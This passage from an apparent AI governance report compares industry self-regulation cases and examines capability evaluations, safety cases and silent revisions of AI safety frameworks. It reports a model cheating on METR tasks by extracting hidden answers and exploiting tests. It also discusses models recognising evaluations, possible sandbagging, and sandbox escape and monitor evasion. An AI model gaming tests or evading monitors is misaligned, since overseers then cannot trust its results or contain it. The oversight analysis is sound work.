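INPO kept its reports from the public. Its officials told GAO that publication would make utilities defensive and less candid. The NRC's resident inspectors could read the reports but not keep copies. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections, but in 1982 the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had also not issued a public safety notice because INPO had already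 warned the industry in private.

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main book on INPO, treats the organization as a surprising success. The title refers to the utilities' belief that an accident at one plant could ruin them all. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) says that the United States has not had a nuclear accident since INPO's creation, and cites research from 1998 that credits INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns. But nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because every utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout.

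INPO had been evaluating American plants for two decades when the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a near miss. In late 2001, NRC inspectors were worried enough about corrosion there to prepare an emergency shutdown order. Senior officials held off, partly to avoid hurting the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. In February 2002, workers examining the reactor found a hole the size of a football in its steel vessel.

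INPO's members have commercial reasons to cooperate. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so safer operation often pays for itself. Companies that have never run a reactor have not seen that benefit. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. The NRC was planning fewer inspections, and its chair defended the plan by citing the industry's strong safety culture.

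### Aviation: the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for American aircraft, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the checking. From 2009 Boeing ran a unit of its own staff, eventually about 1,500 people, whom the FAA authorised to act on its behalf. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The transport department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to this unit, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

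The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and allowed it to move the tail much further. Key FAA engineers did not know about these changes. After MCAS contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people, the FAA convened a panel of aviation authorities from several countries. The panel concluded in its report, the *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

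The most detailed inquiry is the House transportation committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, and had considered the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour.

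The FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft, fine the manufacturer or ground the fleet. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA, but only $243.6 million of that was a criminal penalty. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines.

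Congress had been moving towards more delegation. A law signed three weeks before the first crash required the FAA to delegate fully the tasks listed in a manufacturer's approved manual, unless the agency found a safety or public-interest reason not to. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but added safeguards. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical systems to the FAA, the FAA must approve the employees who act for it, and managers who interfere with those employees face civil penalties. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the ranking of staff for furlough.

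### Banking: the Financial Services Authority

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) also had legal powers that it used sparingly. It wrote the rules for banks, but relied heavily on broad principles and expected each bank's board to work out how to apply them. *The Turner Review* (2009), by the FSA's chairman, traced this approach to a belief that markets largely correct themselves and that senior managers are better placed than regulators to judge a bank's risks. Supervisors focused more on whether a bank had suitable systems and processes than on its business model.

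Northern Rock was a mortgage bank that depended on short-term borrowing from financial markets. In 2008, an internal audit by its regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), found that supervisors had allowed up to 36 months between full assessments of the bank and had not given it a programme for reducing its risks. In June 2007 the FSA approved Northern Rock's use of its own risk models to calculate how much capital it needed, and the bank announced a higher dividend the next month. By September, depositors were queuing to withdraw their money. In *The Run on the Rock* (2008), the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty as a regulator.

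Politicians had wanted a restrained regulator. Prime minister Tony Blair complained in 2005 that respectable companies saw the FSA as an obstacle to efficient business, and later that year Gordon Brown, then finance minister, called for regulation with a "limited touch". The FSA's report *The Failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) argued that if the FSA had demanded more capital or tougher supervision before the crisis, people would almost certainly have accused it of harming London's competitiveness. This is evidence of a political climate, but it doesn't show that ministers intervened in particular cases, and the FSA had an obvious interest in sharing the blame. In its 2013 report on the bank HBOS, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards called the FSA's supervision thoroughly inadequate and criticised it for concentrating on new capital rules while the bank's lending deteriorated.

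The government put £45.5 billion into the Royal Bank of Scotland alone. By the time of the HBOS report, the FSA had fined only one former HBOS executive, and the fine was £500,000. Parliament abolished the FSA in 2013 and divided its work between two new regulators.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who wrote the rule | Who checked | Available sanction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | The trade association; companies set their own targets | The companies; outside certifiers from 2005 | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | No sign of lower pollution than at non-members; probably fewer accidents |
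| INPO | INPO, with its members; the NRC set the legal minimum | INPO's peer teams; separately, the NRC | Peer pressure and insurance costs; NRC fines and shutdowns | Better operations and no repeat of Three Mile Island, but no comparison group |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The FAA | Mostly Boeing staff acting for the FAA | Refusal to certify, fines, grounding | Two crashes and 346 deaths before the FAA grounded the aircraft |
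| FSA before 2008 | The FSA, in broad principles that banks applied | Bank managers, with periodic FSA reviews | Fines, bans and limits on a bank's business | Bank failures and public rescues; few personal penalties |

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" to administer sanctions. The chemical association had no sanction it was willing to use. The FAA and the FSA had severe ones, but the FAA did not know enough about MCAS, and the FSA had not looked hard enough at Northern Rock. After the first crash, the FAA knew about the danger but still hesitated. INPO's experts inspected plants frequently, and an insurer and a regulator could act on the findings. Judging by Davis-Besse, even this combination can fail when the regulator is reluctant to impose the cost of a shutdown.

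INPO's model clearly suits frontier AI in one way, since a dozen companies can inspect one another more easily than 1,500 can. A serious accident at one AI developer might also damage the others. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill thought this kind of shared risk gave oil companies a reason to copy INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission as saying that an industry's reputation may "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members".

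Competition weakens the comparison. King and Lenox point out that government regulation had reduced competition between nuclear utilities, so a plant manager would not lose customers by showing an engineer from another utility how the plant worked. AI developers compete directly, and a peer inspector would see valuable secrets. Independent inspectors could reduce that problem, but they would need enough expertise to understand systems that change every few months. An assessment can also go out of date before a product is released, as happened when Boeing altered MCAS.

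The results of self-regulation are also harder to measure in AI. Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care only because the government already required plants to report their emissions, and they still disagreed about how to adjust for a plant's output. INPO could track unplanned shutdowns, which happen far more often than meltdowns. AI developers have no agreed equivalent of either measure. They could begin by pooling reports of near misses, but a rising count might mean that models were becoming more dangerous or only that companies were reporting more honestly.

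These cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. People study the 737 MAX because it crashed, although American aviation had relied on manufacturers' staff for decades while becoming extremely safe. The United States also had to rescue banks, even though government examiners worked inside the largest ones. INPO attracts attention because it seems to have worked. The cases suggest that informed checks and a usable sanction matter, but they cannot show how often self-regulation succeeds with or without them.

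## Fixed testable standards and capability evaluations

A regulator can check a few of a frontier AI developer's duties much as an inspector checks a chemical plant's emissions, by measuring them against a written limit. Most of the other duties have no agreed limit, and some have no agreed method of measurement.

A fixed testable standard states a requirement in advance, with a test procedure and a pass mark, so that independent testers should reach the same verdict. Car safety works this way. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes how the American road safety regulator puts dummies in cars, crashes the cars into walls, shares the data and sets national standards. Such a standard can specify the crash speed and the maximum force on the dummy, and a car passes if the measured force stays within that limit.

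A capability evaluation has no clear end, because testers cannot know when they have brought out a model's full capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they call for evaluations that bring out those full capabilities.

| | Fixed testable standard | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
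| **What testers measure** | One stated property under stated conditions | The most they can get a model to do |
| **When someone sets the pass mark** | Before the test | Sometimes before, but often a person interprets the result afterwards |
| **Who can repeat the test** | Anyone with the product, the equipment and the written procedure | Testers with similar access, tools, skill and time |
| **What a negative result proves** | The product met the requirement in the test | These testers did not find the ability with these methods |
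| **What a regulator can do with it** | Find a breach and penalise it | Demand the evidence, dispute the conclusion or order more tests |

### From a test result to a decision

To turn an evaluation's score or description into a decision, a developer needs a threshold and a judgement. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. If a model can do that, the developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get such help from it.

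Nobody can safely test whether a model could help a novice build a weapon by having it do so. Testers use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work or a harmless experiment that needs similar skills. They choose how much effort to put into prompting and training the model. Someone then has to decide what the score implies about a real novice with dangerous materials. Two competent teams could make different choices at each step without either making a mistake.

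Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, applies the social-science concepts of validity and reliability to this problem. A measure is valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture, and reliable if it gives consistent results. A fixed standard should be reliable, but it may test the wrong thing. An evaluation is meant to measure the real danger, but different teams may get different results. Kasirzadeh looked mainly at Anthropic's first policy and found its numerical thresholds poorly justified, so numbers alone do not solve the problem. Some developers have since removed numbers from their frameworks.

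The difference matters most when a regulator wants to act. If a car fails a crash test, the regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt. But if a developer decides that its model gives a novice no "meaningful" help, a regulator who disagrees has to show that the developer judged badly, even though the developer knows the model better. A clear standard makes a penalty more likely once a breach is discovered, which is part of the deterrence condition described earlier.

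### What a series of failures proves

Suppose testers ask a model to complete a dangerous task 10 times and it fails every time. Call its true chance of success on each run p. If the runs are independent, the chance of 10 failures is (1 − p)^10. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For n runs without a success, this gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

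With 10 runs, the bound is about 26%. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all 10 runs about one time in 18. With 100 runs, the bound falls to about 3%. Testers would need about 300 consecutive failures to lower it to 1%, and about 3,000 to reach 0.1%.

A 3% bound on the success rate is less reassuring if a malicious user can keep trying. At a true success rate of 3%, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters more for tasks where the user can retry freely. Someone who asks for malicious code can test each answer and discard the failures, but someone whose failed attempt sets off an alarm may not get a second chance.

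The formula also assumes the runs are independent. If testers repeat one badly worded prompt 100 times, the model may fail every time for the same reason, and the 100 runs provide little more information than one.

Neither figure accounts for better elicitation, because p describes one model with a particular prompt, set of tools and time limit. Suppose the model succeeds in 1% of runs with basic tools and in 40% with better ones. A series of 100 runs with the basic tools would have about a 37% chance of producing no successes, and that result would give no information about the 40% rate. More runs with the same setup can narrow the statistical bound without showing what a more skilled tester would have found.

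Ordinary use can also reveal behaviour that the tests did not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff with limited access to a model trained for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, and added monitoring before it restored limited use.

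### How far results move with the method

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

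METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures. Under that rule, Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the cheating attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Excluding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because METR then had no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

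It isn't obvious how to score a model that cheats on a task. Counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might also have been able to do the task honestly, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, and it thinks the wording of the instructions may also affect how often a model cheats.

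METR still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This seems a reasonable expert judgement, but a regulator could not have derived it from the time-horizon test.

Few others could have repeated METR's work. Under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI gave METR a version of Sol without its usual guardrails and access to the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

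Scores can vary almost as much even when nobody disputes how to mark the answers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports Astra's scores on two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter.

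The harness affected scores more than the reasoning effort setting did. Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its score at maximum effort on the Standard harness. OpenAI had already found a similar effect with Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its conversations.

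These games don't measure a dangerous ability, but a test that did would have the same problem. If a law had set a threshold of 80%, Astra would have scored below it on one harness and far above it on the other. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model faces the same conditions. A regulator worried about misuse would want the higher score, because users can also have the better tools. People easily confuse the two scores. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

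Models can also recognise that they are in a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often identify an alignment test and its precise purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models. For all six, a simple classifier given one test prompt and one prompt typical of real use could tell which was which more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

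A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews research on both recognition and behaviour change. Knecht and colleagues found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, their behaviour changes little. But Hua and colleagues showed that the problem can occur by training a model to change its behaviour when it recognised a test. They restored its normal behaviour by adjusting its internal activity, which requires access most outside testers lack. The same review reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Test recognition most undermines tests of how a model chooses to behave, but capability evaluations could also be misleading if a model deliberately underperforms.

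### The case against fixed standards

A regulator might respond by fixing the harness, the marking rule and the pass mark in advance. This would make results easier to compare, but the standard could be out of date almost immediately. On the same Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and its successor scored 62.7%. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games, but Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. A legislature is unlikely to be better than a benchmark's designers at predicting which measure will last.

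A company can also design its product to pass the test. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy when they measured exhaust from moving cars. Volkswagen could cheat because the test was predictable, but the clear limit also made the breach easier to prove once someone measured emissions on the road. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

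An AI developer could do something similar by training a model on the questions in a known test. Testers can guard against this by keeping the questions secret, though outsiders then cannot repeat the test. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is using exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Secrecy does not help if a model recognises from the style of the questions that it is being tested. A model may learn to do this without anyone at the company intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that detected the test.

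Many risks have no agreed test that a law could set as a standard. Kasirzadeh points out that several models together might cause a catastrophe, or that one might contribute through a long chain of events. A test of a single model would miss both. A pass mark for honesty is also hard to define, since a model could answer every test question truthfully and still deceive someone later. A law that required a test anyway might give the public false confidence and give the company a certificate to show in court.

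These objections apply more to standards for what a model can do or how it will behave than to standards for what the company has to do. For example, a deadline for reporting an incident does not become obsolete when the next model comes out.

### Which duties can have a fixed standard now

OpenAI has adopted a rule with time limits that an auditor could check. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. If the alert suggests a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and all use of Astra with tools.

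This is currently a company target. A regulator could turn it into a standard by requiring a response within 30 minutes and testing it with harmless fake alerts, much as Braithwaite's quality manager tested his own laboratory. The time stamps would show whether staff had responded on time, but not whether the monitor had missed something important.

Containment can also have a fixed minimum standard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access, and describes cutting the whole computing cluster off from the internet. An inspector could test this by running a program inside the cluster that tries to contact a list of outside addresses, and the company would fail if any connection succeeded. OpenAI also has its strongest models look for a way out, which is a capability evaluation rather than a fixed test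 because a better model might find a route the others missed.

In October, NIST and two American security agencies published 10 voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists several that an inspector could check, including a strict list of permitted network connections and a way to shut an agent down quickly. The agencies also tell developers to expect agents to find weaknesses frequently, so a company that passes these checks may still be unable to contain its model.

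The table separates the part of each duty that could have a fixed answer from the part that still needs judgement.

| Duty | What a fixed test could settle | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Report incidents | Did the report arrive by the deadline? | Was the event serious enough to report? |
| Respond to alerts | Did staff clear the alert or pause the run in time? | Does the monitor detect the right behaviour? |
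| Contain the model | Can a program reach a listed outside address? | Could a more capable model escape another way? |
| Keep records | Can an employee alter a stored transcript? | What do the records reveal about why the model acted? |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Did the company run the required tests before release? | Has the model crossed a capability threshold? |
| Prevent misuse | Did the model refuse enough of a secret set of requests? | Is the remaining risk acceptable? |

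Even a reporting deadline depends on how an incident is defined. The October document defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies or security. It excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the agent. A developer could therefore miss a deadline because it honestly thought an event was insignificant, or because it had not yet worked out whether an attacker was responsible. A law could reduce this problem by listing events that a company must always report, whatever the cause, such as an agent gaining access to another organisation's systems.

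If a regulator enforced only the fixed parts, it could get punctual reports from a company that made poor decisions about risk. American meat plant inspectors had the same problem. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on implementing SB 53, says California will need stronger capacity for evaluation and assessment. The law lets government bodies verify companies' claims, but they need people who can judge those claims.

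### Safety cases

A third form is the safety case, in which the developer has to explain the reasoning behind its judgement. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing a system as well as deploying it.

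Suppose a developer claims that a training run will not cause harm outside the company. It supports this with three smaller claims: the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful, the sandbox will probably stop an attempt, and the monitors will probably catch whatever gets through. The developer has evidence that each protection fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together in one case in 1,000. But a model skilled enough to break out of the sandbox may also be good at evading monitors. If the monitors miss half of the attempts that escape the sandbox, the risk is five times higher, at one in 200. A reviewer can then ask for evidence of how often the monitors catch attempts that escape the sandbox.

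Fixed tests and capability evaluations can both provide evidence for a safety case. A connection test might support the claim about the sandbox, and an attack by expert testers might show its limits. The conclusion still depends on judgement, but critics can see which assumption they disagree with.

OpenAI's September proposal would require such documentation before a frontier training run continues. Its guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They apply only to reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, and leave out both internal and external deployment. OpenAI suggests that developers track whether models recognise tests, set thresholds that would block a run, and store records of agents' actions that nobody can later edit.

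The procedure for reviewing a safety case is more demanding than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, it would work as follows:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another employee writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond.
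3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

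The individual vetoes are better than leaving the decision to the chief executive. A team that wants to start a training run will look for evidence in favour of it when making a safety case, and the dissent report addresses this weakness. But the people with vetoes all work for OpenAI, and the company could change the procedure. A public agency with the power to reject a safety case would be a stronger check if it had the expertise to use that power.

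OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. By November it was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release.

The company has also brought in outsiders to examine parts of the argument. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the four claims that Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, will assess. They are that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong testing does not bring out subversion, that the model has not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims depend on one another. If a model could hide its reasoning, the absence of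 known attempts during internal use would be much weaker evidence, because staff might have missed one.

Apollo plans to publish its methods and conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions, so readers will have a better idea of what is missing, though they may still be unable to check the argument themselves.

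### Who is writing the standards

Much of the American work falls to NIST and a small centre within it, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. The Associated Press reported in November that it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

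NIST's most advanced work is on incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to adapt its main guide on responding to computer security incidents to cover AI, and may add a section on harm that doesn't involve a security breach. NIST will also convene a group on monitoring and containing AI agents. This work is useful preparation for fixed standards, but the guidance is voluntary.

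The White House has separately produced a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that officials had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reported that the text was still unpublished in September. Even if the framework contains precise tests, outsiders cannot repeat them or tell whether a company passed.

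The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the EU formally recognises a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. The work has concentrated on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring. It is late, and the EU has given this as one reason for delaying some of the Act's requirements. Developers of frontier models rely on the Code of Practice instead.

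Companies can already use international standards, but these mostly concern management. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework was informed by emerging standards, including ISO 42001. That standard sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, but no pass mark for the safety of a frontier model. Given the record of certification to management standards in the chemical industry, an AI company's certificate would be weak evidence that its models are safe.

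Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on one. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) gives its provisional name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and says the body would set practical benchmarks for the three companies' public safety commitments. SAFA would also write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The Accord commits companies to "robust internal controls" and an external auditor but lacks criteria for the auditor to apply, which SAFA could supply.

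The planners have not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISSI. They do not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta, whose chief executive has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, or many developers of open models. Some people in the industry fear that the largest companies could use the standards to keep competitors out.

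Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a body backed by the US government and compared it to FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. FINRA answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which must approve most of its rules. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies now plan to go ahead without government oversight. Unless that changes, no public agency could stop SAFA from lowering a pass mark that its members found too expensive to meet.

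## How the texts of the frameworks have changed

Frontier AI developers have been rewriting their safety frameworks since 2024, and most of the old versions are still public. Anyone can compare them with the new ones, but few people will, because a framework can contain more than 70 commitments. Most readers rely on the company's own account of what it changed.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much those accounts leave out. Zhu collected the frameworks of the 12 developers that had published one, along with the changelog, marked-up copy or announcement that came with each revision. Seven of the 12 had issued at least two versions by July 2026: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had issued only one.

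### Measuring silent revision

Zhu counts as a commitment any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". For 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions, Zhu looked for each old commitment in the new text, then for new commitments with no predecessor. This produced 710 entries. A change is material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a test result. Renumbering a section or rewording it at the same strength does not count.

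Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn of each material change. Meta, for example, announced in its 2026 changelog that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve, but its changelog mentions only "adjusting the update cadence". Zhu calls this change partially announced because a reader learns its topic but not its direction. In April 2025 OpenAI added a footnote under which compressed or fine-tuned versions of a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. None of the 12 items in its changelog mentions the footnote, so this change is silent.

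If M is the number of material changes, P the number partially announced and S the number that are silent, the two rates are

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

Eight of the 12 revisions came with an account of what had changed. For those eight, M is 392, P is 134 and S is 118. The strict rate, (P + S)/M, is 64%, and developers fully announced the other 36% of changes. The lenient rate, S/M, is 30%.

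The rates leave out xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71% and the lenient rate to about 43%. The rates also depend on how finely the researcher divides the text, because one line in a changelog may cover several commitments. When Zhu treated a whole section as announced if the developer had identified any change in it, the rates fell to 49% and 20%.

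| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 (April 2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version (February 2026) | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
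| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 (July 2026) | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

Across all 12 revisions, developers materially changed 306 existing commitments. They weakened, removed or moved 230 of them (75%). Zhu counts a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one way and weaker in another. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70%.

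The 75% also excludes 173 new commitments. If each of these counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up slightly less than half of all material changes. That would overstate the strengthening, since even a new sentence about what a company "may" do counts as a commitment. But a framework can lose some promises and gain others, as Meta's did in 2026.

Developers were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The contrast is sharpest in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, where the company fully announced eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings.

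This difference comes almost entirely from partial announcements. On the lenient measure, developers omitted 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings altogether, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But they were more likely to mention the topic of a weakening without explaining that the commitment had become weaker.

Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. In her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, Diane Vaughan described how specialisation can stop anyone in an organisation from seeing the whole of its work. The people who write a changelog might likewise record the changes they had in mind and miss the rest, but then they should miss strengthenings as often as weakenings. Other sociologists describe organisations that show outsiders one thing and do another, which would make bad news harder to find. Zhu thinks the second explanation fits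 the results better but does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. Given the lenient results, ordinary oversights are also a plausible explanation.

### How reliable the figures are

Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. One of Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass, repeated it three times and recoded the disputed entries without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 entries. Zhu, who had written the coding rules and formed the hypothesis, settled the disagreements.

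Anthropic is one of the companies under study, and its two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes used to calculate the silence rates. Without them, the strict rate would be 66% instead of 64%. Leaving Anthropic out of the count of weakenings lowers that share from 75% to 67%. The main results therefore do not depend on Anthropic's documents, and there is no obvious sign that Claude judged Anthropic leniently because Anthropic made it. A check by independent people or another company's models would be better, and Zhu has released the materials needed for one.

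The two models that coded the sample agreed closely with Zhu's answers on whether a change was material, scoring 0.94 and 1.00 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed less on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent, scoring 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or partial.

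The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that developers fully announce only a minority of changes is fairly secure, but the exact share they never mention is much less certain.

### How demanding the frameworks were

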